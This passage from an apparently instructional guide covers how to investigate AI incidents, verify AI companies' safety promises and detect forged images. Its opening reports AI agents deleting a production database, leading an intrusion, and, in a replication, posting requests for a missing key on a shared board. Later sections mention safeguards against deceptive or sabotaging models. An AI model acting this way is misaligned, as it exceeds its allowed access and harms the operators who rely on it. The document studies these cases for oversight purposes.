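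Even when AI was clearly involved, the original event may have happened differently from the replication. Wang and colleagues write that the Replit agent's "commands" deleted the database. In the replication, the commands included running a set of tests, which the original agent may not have done. The original agent may also have used a different model, and the replication leaves out its long earlier conversation with its user. News reports rarely give the model's version, its hidden instructions or what it had read just before the harmful step.

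The same problem affects their replication of the Hugging Face incident, which tests only how the agents began to coordinate. They gave 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 separate tasks, half of which were impossible without a missing key. When a settings file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. In the control, where the file listed a read-only page instead, none of 70 agents posted anything. But METR found that OpenAI's agents had improvised their message board from Artifactory, which was there to supply software packages. That is probably harder than using a board the settings already list. The replication makes METR's account more plausible, but the evidence that OpenAI's agents coordinated comes from their recorded messages.

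A failed replication doesn't show that a report is false. In the version of the replication built with cloud tools, none of the models repeated the deletion that Bollinger and colleagues blame for the Amazon outage. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the reports describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it. The failure therefore gives little support to Amazon's denial. Some other incidents were reproduced only with older models, which suggests that current models no longer make those mistakes.

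An investigator with the original transcript could test a suspected cause more directly by replaying the situation the agent faced with one thing changed. Wang and colleagues tried this on 208 harmful sessions from their own experiments. They restarted each session just before the harmful step and had the same model choose again five times, first with nothing changed and then with one change, such as an added warning about the hazard. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more. Such a test still could not prove why the agent in a real incident acted as it did the first time, because a model's choices are partly random.

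Few outsiders could run such a test today. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. OpenAI stopped running the research model that led the Hugging Face intrusion on 25 July, so an outside team would have to persuade the company to restore it.

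## Checking what AI companies say about their safety practices

An AI incident is an event that outsiders can investigate. When an AI company says it has tested a model for dangerous abilities or withheld a model from release, outsiders may have only its statement to examine. An investigator therefore starts by asking whether anyone outside the company could tell if it hadn't done what it said.

### Turning a promise into a checkable statement

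A promise that outsiders can check has four parts:

- **An actor:** the company, or the part of it, that has to do something.
- **An act:** what it has to do or avoid doing.
- **A deadline or trigger:** the date or event by which it has to act.
- **An observable result:** something that will exist if the company keeps the promise and won't if it doesn't.

An investigator can check a commitment such as "We will publish a model card on the day we release each new model" by noting the release date and looking for the card. The commitment specifies who will act, what they will do, when, and for which models, whereas "We take security seriously" specifies only who.

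Some claims in a safety report are easier for outsiders to check than others. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, describes a setting that lets users choose which websites the agent may visit. Anyone with access to the product can block a site and see whether the agent still reaches it. The report also describes the model's safety training, which is harder to check because outsiders can observe only how the finished model behaves.

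Investigators should take the wording of a promise from the company's own text, because news reports can change a promise when they summarize it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several safety measures on 30 November 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic was holding back the public release of its latest model, giving its researchers six more weeks to work on safeguards. But the Associated Press reported a six-week delay in training (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

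*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage showing that the Associated Press was right. The six-week pause applies to pretraining (the long first stage of training) for Anthropic's next model. The pause on releases is separate and has no stated length. Someone who relied on CyberScoop might wrongly accuse Anthropic of breaking its word if it released a model after four weeks.

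### Three promises from Anthropic

Three of the measures in Amodei's essay differ greatly in how much outsiders can see:

| Promise | How long it lasts | What would show a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers | A new frontier model on general sale too early | Anyone |
| A later start to pretraining the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Records of a run that began on the original schedule | Staff and invited evaluators |
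| No use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | The first 14 days after training | Records of such use | Staff and invited evaluators |

**The release pause** is the easiest to monitor. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. An investigator can save Anthropic's public model list every day and check it for new models.

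The wording still gives Anthropic a lot of leeway. A release to a few selected customers is not a general release, and a small, cheap model may not count as a frontier model. "Recently" gives no starting date, so a model released in early November would not prove a breach. The pause also ends when Anthropic decides its classifiers are good enough, and Amodei gives no score they must reach. Months without a new model would be only weak evidence that safety was the reason, because a company whose next model wasn't ready would also release nothing.

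**The pretraining delay** is much harder to check. To measure it, an outsider would need Anthropic's planned and actual start dates, and neither is public. The essay gives only months. If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, Anthropic must have planned to start between 20 and 30 November. If it planned to start earlier, the delay is longer than six weeks.

Satellite images can't show whether Anthropic has delayed a training run, because a data center busy with other work looks the same. Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay does not stop research, so Anthropic can use the chips for experiments or for answering customers. Anthropic also shares Colossus 2 with other companies, so a month of low activity there would be weak evidence about what Anthropic was doing. A future model card might give the dates of the training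 run, but those would also be the company's own claim.

There is still some reason to believe Amodei. Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November, according to Ortutay, and investors can sue a listed company that knowingly misleads them about something important. But the announcement is weaker evidence than OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, because it makes Anthropic look good. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although one day's price doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

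Only people inside Anthropic can see its **14-day wait**. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise that, for 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not apply that model to research aimed at making future models more capable. A company can finish training a model well before disclosing that it exists, so the two weeks may be over before outsiders know about the model.

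To check the promise, someone with access to Anthropic's systems would need records of when training ended, who used the model over the next 14 days, and what each person was working on. People would probably argue most about the last of these, because an engineer who asks the model to repair a data-processing program may be helping with both a safety experiment and the next training run. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and it calls the wait an experiment, so it could end the practice without breaking the promise.

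Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of very rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If the estimates are roughly right, the wait matters more than the pretraining delay, but outsiders have no way to check it.

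### Comparing policy versions and release dates

Many promises appear in a company's safety policy, which it can rewrite. To find out what has changed, an investigator needs a saved copy of each version. A text-comparison program will list every difference, but most of them will be trivial. The important ones usually fall into a few groups:

- a promise that has disappeared;
- a weaker verb, such as "aim to" in place of "will";
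- a higher threshold before a safeguard applies;
- a narrower definition, so that the same promise covers fewer models or fewer threats.

The investigator then compares the date of each change with the dates of model releases. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025. It narrowed the security standard for the company's third safety level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied that safety level to it. The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard with the release in mind. It doesn't show that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, because that depends on security measures that outsiders can't inspect.

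The same method works for model cards and system cards, which serve a similar purpose. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, 22 days later. Google said the first release was experimental. Also in April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In both cases the dates were clear, and the dispute was about which releases the companies' promises covered.

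A company may also revise a safety report after its original date, so anyone who quotes one should say which version they read. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and its report on the risk that the model would sabotage its developers' work is dated 11 February. METR (2026), the nonprofit that later examined the Hugging Face intrusion, received a revised version on 3 March and published a review on 12 March, 35 days after the model's release. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the revised one, though not necessarily in the same words.

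### What the law makes companies publish

Companies published these documents voluntarily until California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made some of them compulsory on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

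These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change the framework materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A 22-day delay like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore now break the law.

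The European Union's AI Act requires less publication. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Both the Act and the code send much of the useful detail to regulators:

| | What the public sees | What only regulators see |
|---|---|---|
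| SB 53 | The safety framework, changes to it, and a report on each new frontier model | Summaries of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation, on request, and reports of serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and model reports |

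SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. An outsider can quickly check whether a document exists and was published on time, but the regulator has to judge whether it is complete. A public records request won't help with that, because SB 53 exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law.

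The split matters for promises like Anthropic's 14-day wait, which concerns a model the company is using internally. If such use created a catastrophic risk, Anthropic would send its assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so breaking a promise made in one can also break the law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of such a violation within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026.

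OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

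Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework. According to OpenAI, the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model.

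Put in the form of a checkable statement, the two sides agree on the actor, the act and the deadline:

- OpenAI must have the safeguards in place before it deploys the model.
- On the Midas Project's reading, a "high" cybersecurity rating is enough to trigger this duty.
- On OpenAI's reading, the model must also be capable of long-range autonomy.

On the first reading, public documents are almost enough to decide the case, because OpenAI itself announced the rating. A safeguard could exist without being mentioned in a document, but OpenAI's reply was about whether the framework required the safeguards. On the second reading, the answer depends on how autonomous the model is, which OpenAI itself tests.

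OpenAI's position is weaker because it released the clarification together with the model it applied to. Amending the framework months earlier would have shown how OpenAI understood the rule before it had a model to defend. But OpenAI explained its reading openly, which makes a deliberate attempt to mislead less likely. SB 53 leaves enforcement to California's attorney general, who can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and could demand internal records that the Midas Project never saw.

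### Scorecards and trackers

Other groups check many promises at once. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as outside testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned eight of these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies using their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was 53%.

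The scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the practice. Companies have good reason to keep security measures secret, and it is unlikely that 11 large technology companies had no protection at all.

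The study puts much of the blame on the commitments themselves. Their wording was often vague, and the White House set up no system for monitoring companies' actions or reporting them to the public. Two years later, it was still highly uncertain from public information what companies had done to meet their commitments. The study recommends that future commitments be specific to each company and written so that the public can verify them.

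The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, publishes a broader scorecard called the AI Safety Index. Outside experts grade companies on public documents and on their answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The grades reflect what companies disclosed before SB 53 took effect, when California did not yet require it. The institute's position may influence what it chooses to grade, but it publishes the evidence behind the grades.

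Trackers look for changes instead of giving grades. The Midas Project runs one that monitors AI companies' policy pages. In March 2025, the group found that Anthropic had removed text about the White House commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments. Deleted text doesn't show whether staff have stopped doing what it described, but it gives reporters a precise question to ask the company.

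### Disclosure and safety

All these checks measure what companies publish, so they would underrate a careful company that publishes little and could overrate a careless one with good writers. Amodei conceded part of this point in September, writing about Anthropic's model cards and risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

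A company's safety report can support a conclusion poorly even when outside reviewers accept that conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied partly on evidence that emerged after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Scoring the model's safety only on the report's argument would have lowered its score, even though METR thought the risk was very low.

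Publishing safety information gives other people something to test. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a specific breach only because OpenAI had published a framework, a risk rating and a safety report that could be compared. If OpenAI had published nothing, it might have done the same thing and faced no accusation. Publishing a materially misleading statement about compliance is also now illegal under SB 53.

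This reply justifies reading the documents closely, but a disclosure score still doesn't measure safety. Close reading also gives companies a reason to be vague, since it's easier to show that they broke a precise promise. A scorecard can reduce that incentive by giving no credit for promises that nobody could check. Researchers should report whether a company published the results of a particular test, and avoid the word "safe" unless someone has examined the test itself.

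### What outside testers can add

Outside testers can sometimes check a company's safety claims against material that the public can't see, and companies have shared such material with METR. For METR's 2025 review of a pilot risk report, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique of the report by an internal team, sample test data, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a particular capability threshold. An internal critique is especially useful because the staff who write it know where the weak points are.

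The clearest benefit so far came from comparing a public document with its private version. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

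The public statement was literally consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close and how uncertain that estimate was. Comparing public documents could not have revealed this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

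METR published a longer assessment on the same day, 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied test results, computing use, staffing data and employee surveys. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

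Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Disclosing the gaps this way is much better than silent redaction, because readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

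METR adds an independent judgment of what the records show, but it is also not a second source for the underlying facts, since the records came from Anthropic. If Anthropic had supplied a false staffing figure, METR might have repeated it.

Evaluators working permanently inside the company could reduce this problem, because they could look for records that nobody had selected for them. Anthropic has begun giving METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", according to CyberScoop. Amodei wants the law to require such access at all frontier AI companies, so that evaluators can verify that safety practices "operate as described". Evaluators with this access would be well placed to check the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait. Anthropic currently grants the access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

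### Staff who speak out

Employees know things that outside testers don't think to ask about. Interviewing them is closed-source work, but the letters and posts they publish are open sources. These statements need the same checks as a company's. The investigator has to separate what the employee saw from what they concluded, and ask what the employee and the company each gain from their account.

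OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows how difficult it can be to check AI companies' claims about safety. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October and that OpenAI publicly defended its decision the next day. OpenAI also sent its staff an internal memo, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

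OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denies firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He says talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

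Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited their handling of information. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether this was the real reason for the dismissals. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. Korbak's report of what he was told is firsthand evidence of the stated reason, while Balesni's belief about the motive is an inference. OpenAI had access to the messages and its own investigation, but it has not said publicly which messages broke which policy.

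The written policy and the messages would answer much of the first question. METR presumably has copies of whatever it received, but it may have agreed to keep them confidential. To judge the motive, an investigator could check whether OpenAI had punished other employees for similar disclosures unrelated to safety.

The researchers also say the way OpenAI has talked about their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, reporters and invited evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff. SB 53 forbids large AI developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. An employee who takes a concern only to METR, a private organization, can't rely on this protection.

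## Fake images, documents and chat transcripts

A letter from dismissed employees or a photograph of a gas turbine is useful only if it is genuine. Forgery has become much easier since investigators developed their methods, but some kinds of evidence are still harder to fake than others. A fake picture of a real place has to match many details that anyone can check, whereas a fake chat only has to sound plausible.

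| Evidence | What a forger has to get right | Check most likely to expose a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Ground photograph or video | Lettering, hands, shadows and the layout of the place | Tracing the earliest copy and matching fixed objects to the location |
| Satellite image | The state of the site on that date, the resolution and the angle of the sun | Another company's image from a nearby date |
| Permit | File number, officials' names and technical figures | The agency's own copy |
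| Leaked memo | The company's style, job titles and internal facts | Details that outsiders can confirm elsewhere |
| Screenshot of a chat | The look of the app and a believable reply | A share link or the company's server records |
| Agent's log | The format, the times and the result of every command | Records on a machine the forger doesn't control |

### Photographs and video from the ground

In March 2026 ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran from its database because it suspected AI manipulation in some of them. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) describe in *Fact check* how such pictures reached newsrooms. An Iranian agency, SalamPix, supplied them to Abaca Press in France, which passed them on to larger agencies. Der Spiegel, the Dutch branch of RTL and the German broadcaster DW all published some. Nobody looked closely, because German law generally lets newsrooms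 trust pictures from established agencies and DW receives about 140,000 pictures a day. An investigator who found one of these pictures in four agencies' databases would still have had only one source, SalamPix.

The pictures contained mistakes visible on close inspection. In a street scene from Tehran, the writing on a wall was not in any language and a building's walls bulged. In another picture, a gunman wore two different shoes and part of his right hand was missing. Mistakes like these are good evidence that a picture is fake, but their absence is only weak evidence that it is real, because image generators make fewer of them than they used to.

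Sweden's public broadcaster, SVT, made a similar error with video. On 23 November 2025 its current affairs program Agenda showed about nine seconds of an AI-generated clip from social media, in which a local police officer seemed to confront agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Nobody had asked SVT's own specialists about the clip in time. They raised the alarm during the broadcast, according to an SVT newsletter (2026), and a later check confirmed that they were right.

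SVT told the Swedish regulator that the clip only illustrated a report whose facts it had verified. The regulator found that showing the clip without a label had made the report misleading, but cleared SVT because it had corrected the mistake properly.

A small edit to a real photograph threatens compliance checks more than an invented scene does. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a Chinese case in which someone submitted a photograph, edited to remove two parked vehicles, as proof that a fire hazard was gone. Everything else in the picture was real, so geolocation would have confirmed the place. The researchers gave the original and the edited version to 24 detection systems, and none judged both correctly. A site visit would have exposed the edit, and a second photograph from another angle might have too.

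### Satellite fakes from the Iran war

Forgers also make satellite fakes by starting from a genuine image. In March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, the Tehran Times posted two pictures of an American radar in Qatar, supposedly before and after an Iranian strike. The post had more than 950,000 views. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports that the site was a US naval base in Bahrain, and that the "before" picture was a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025. The "after" picture was an AI-altered version of it. According to Dawn, a row of cars stood in exactly the same positions in both pictures.

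Geolocation alone would not have exposed the forgery, because the roads and buildings came from a real place. Images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed real damage to the base, so anyone who inferred that Iran had missed it from the fact that the image was fake would have been wrong.

Other forgers were more careless. One picture of burning oil fields in Qatar had Google Gemini's visible watermark in a corner. Another showed smoke plumes that had all reached nearly the same stage, and came from an account posing as MizarVision, a Chinese satellite analysis company that doesn't post on X. NDTV's *AI-Generated Fake Satellite Images Fuel Misinformation In US-Iran War* describes a third image with meaningless coordinates printed on it. Published cases like these probably make satellite fakes look easier to recognize than they are, because fakes that go unnoticed aren't reported.

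### Google's satellite image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google made such fakes much easier to produce by adding a "create image" button to the web version of Google Earth. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, recommended it for picturing Pompeii before the eruption or a new building on an empty lot. According to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, the tool used the user's current map view as the base for a new image. The user then typed the changes they wanted. A fake could therefore start from the correct coastline, roads and buildings.

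Google Earth's new AI image tool alarmed open-source investigators because Google Earth is one of the main references they use to check other pictures. "Today, it added a button that makes things up," wrote Henk van Ess, an expert on digital investigations, in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). The news agency AFP used the tool to create fake images of an explosion in Paris and a nuclear site in Iran. The broadcaster NPR used it to show Iran's Kharg Island on fire, according to *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026). Matt Korda, who studies nuclear weapons, used it to add a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one.

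Google replied that it blocked harmful topics and that every image had an invisible watermark, SynthID, which people could check with Gemini or Google Lens. It also said the images were not visible to other Google Earth users, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). This means nobody could alter the reference map itself, but a user could still post a screenshot elsewhere. Korda writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) that researchers quickly disproved Google's assurance about the watermark, and that casual viewers would not bother to check for one anyway.

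Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, one day after launching it. It said people had shared screenshots that appeared to break its policies, and that it was working on stronger safeguards. People can still edit Google Earth images in another program, though this is less convenient. Brumfiel reports that the makers of the Bahrain fake appear to have combined Google Earth with Google's AI months before the launch.

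The same technique could add a steel frame to an empty construction site or remove turbines from a parking lot. A doctored image would have made Khazna's premature claim about its steel structures in Ajman look more convincing, but the free Sentinel-2 images would still have contradicted it.

### Maps that hide real sites

Mapping companies have also altered satellite images, usually to hide something. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex, which runs Russia's main online map, had pasted copied pieces of forest over its image of a missile site near Kronstadt, outside St Petersburg. Yandex had previously blurred such places, according to Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026). The Insider's *Russian tech giant Yandex puts fake forest over satellite image* mentions seams and repeated patches of vegetation in the altered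 image.

In *OSINT Field Notes #13*, Strick (2026) compared the Yandex map with images from Google Earth and the mapping company Esri, and found buildings and paved areas under the trees. Meduza reports that foreign maps show the missile batteries in images from before April 2026 but not in later ones, perhaps because the military had moved them. Someone who checked only a recent image would have found the site but might have doubted that it ever held missiles.

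Blurring a site shows analysts where to look. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026) reports that journalists from several countries found nearly 120 places near Russia's western border that were blurred on Yandex. Korda told one of the broadcasters involved that the censorship wasn't worth the trouble, because analysts could use other providers. A well-made fake forest covering the site would be harder to notice than a blur, because nothing in the picture would suggest that something was hidden.

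South Korea's Naver Maps has also shown copied images of forest over a military area in Seoul. A government that wanted to conceal a data center could demand the same from a domestic mapping company, but would have much less influence over foreign ones.

### Testing a suspicious satellite image

The best first step in checking a satellite image is to ask whoever posted it which satellite took it and when. Companies that sell satellite images usually list each one in a catalog, with the time of capture and the angles of the camera and the sun. An investigator can then buy the original and compare it with the posted copy, which exposes most edits made after the sale.

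It doesn't expose edits by the provider. In 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found that an image he had bought of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area. Dutch law required companies to obscure military sites, according to the Federation's *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities*.

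A second provider's image is therefore better evidence if its date is close enough, but it may take time to get. During the Iran war, Planet Labs lengthened the delay on its images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder. Free Sentinel-2 images might still show whether a large building had burned down, but not whether a radar dish was damaged.

Investigators can check other things without buying anything:

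- **Resolution.** A car is about half as long as one Sentinel-2 pixel, so a picture in which people can count cars did not come from that satellite.
- **Shadows.** The base in Bahrain is at about 26° N. By the formula for solar noon, a 10-meter mast there casts a shadow of about 8.6 meters on 10 February and 5.9 meters on 10 March. If a forger kept the shadows from the February image and dated the fake 10 March, they would be almost half as long again as they should be.
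- **The satellite's pass.** Orbits are predictable, and anyone can use public tracking data to calculate whether a satellite was above the site at the stated time. Many of these satellites cross a place at about the same hour on each pass, often in the middle of the morning, so afternoon shadows would need an explanation.

A careful forger could pass all three checks by editing a recent image and quoting its real catalog entry. Only the original or an independent image would then reveal the change. If the catalog has no matching entry, the image is suspicious but not necessarily false, because providers don't make every image public.

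### How well detectors work

Detection programs look for traces that image generators leave, such as unusual noise or textures. They usually work well on the kinds of images in their training data and much worse on others.

Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs of similar subjects:

| Type of system | Fakes caught, on average | Real photographs wrongly flagged, on average |
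|---|---|---|
| 10 visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| 6 AI models specialized in forgery | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| 8 general-purpose AI models | 51.9% | 5.6% |

Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose model, performed best overall, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.57% of the real photographs. FakeVLM caught more fakes (66.5%) but flagged almost half of the real photographs. At least 18 of the 24 systems accepted the same 222 fakes as real. Combining systems would help somewhat, since Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten visual detectors missed, but their false alarms would also add up.

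Scores on older tests did not reliably predict scores on this benchmark. The visual detector PE-518 averaged 95% on eight earlier benchmarks but 60.6% on this one. Both figures weight fakes and real photographs equally, so guessing would score 50%.

New generators are part of the reason detectors fail. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for studying these failures, measures the chance that a detector scores a random fake image higher than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was about 0.86 on the ordinary test and about 0.75 on a separate "Expert" set of generators.

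Compression causes more errors because it removes fine detail that many detectors need. *TextRich* (2026), which covers posters, screenshots and other text-heavy images made with GPT-Image-2, found that JPEG compression harmed the best detector more than the other changes tested. All the fakes were originally PNG files and some of the real images were JPEGs, so the detector's good results before compression may have come partly from recognizing the file type.

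Video detectors have the same weakness. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024, and the video detectors scored about 50% lower than on older benchmarks.

In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) trained and tested five detectors of fake satellite images. One of the best, AIDE, was 99% accurate on familiar material. Its accuracy fell to 89% on fakes from new generators, and to 81% when the real images also came from new sources. Another detector, Co-Spy, misclassified 46% of the genuine images from new sources as fake. A genuine picture of a data center could therefore fail such a test just because it came from an unfamiliar satellite.

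The detectors in that study classify each image as a whole. Separate programs are designed to mark the altered area, but copied objects are especially hard for them to locate. People, however, easily noticed Yandex's copied trees.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when fakes are rare. The chance that a flagged image is really fake is

P(fake | flagged) = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

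where r is the share of fakes the detector catches, f is the share of real images it wrongly flags, and p is the share of fakes among all the images.

Suppose DW ran Gemini-3.8-Flash on its 140,000 agency pictures a day, and one picture in 1,000 was fake. At the rates Yu and colleagues measured, the day's results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 140 fakes | 84 | 56 |
| 139,860 real pictures | 2,196 | 137,664 |

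Only 84 of the 2,280 flagged pictures, or 3.7%, would be fake. Staff would have to check all 2,280 by hand, and another 56 fakes would still get through.

The same detector is much more useful on images that are already suspicious. If 30% of the images an investigator receives from anonymous accounts are fake, about 94% of those it flags will be fake. But about 15% of the images that pass will be fake, so a pass is still weak evidence that an image is real.

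A detector's reliability depends heavily on how often it flags real photographs as fake, and this rate can vary greatly even between detectors of similar design. *SSAFE* (2026) found that detectors correctly passed between 29.7% and 98.3% of real photographs, depending on their training images. An investigator should not rely on a detector whose maker advertises a single accuracy figure.

A detector's confidence score has the same limitation. The detection tool ImageWhisperer flagged the fake picture of Qatar's oil fields with 73% confidence. That score doesn't account for how common fakes are among such pictures, so it is not the probability that the image is fake. The Gemini watermark in the corner was much better evidence.

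### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

People often ask a chatbot whether a picture is fake instead of using a specialized detector. Chatbots did better than detectors on average in the test by Yu and colleagues, but partly because they read the text around a picture. The researchers had 126 of the fakes both as complete posts and cropped to the picture alone. GPT-5.6-sol caught 62% of these in the complete posts but only 34% after cropping. In one case it rejected a fake picture of a train because of a watermark from the video generator Sora, but accepted the picture as plausible news footage when the watermark was cropped out.

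Chatbots also use background information about events to judge images. Kimi-K3 labelled a fake picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire as fake, partly because the sign had survived the real fire. GPT-5.6-sol labelled it real, citing lighting and terrain consistent with a real fire. Both explanations sound reasonable, so a user who asked only GPT-5.6-sol would have had no warning that its answer was wrong.

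A chatbot's knowledge of past events helps least with breaking news. It might call a genuine picture fake because the event happened after its training and seems unlikely. False alarm rates also vary widely between chatbots, and MiniMax-M3 flagged almost 17% of the real photographs. Investigators should ignore a chatbot's verdict and check its reasons. For example, they can reliably establish whether the Hollywood sign survived, but they can't test a claim like "the lighting looks natural".

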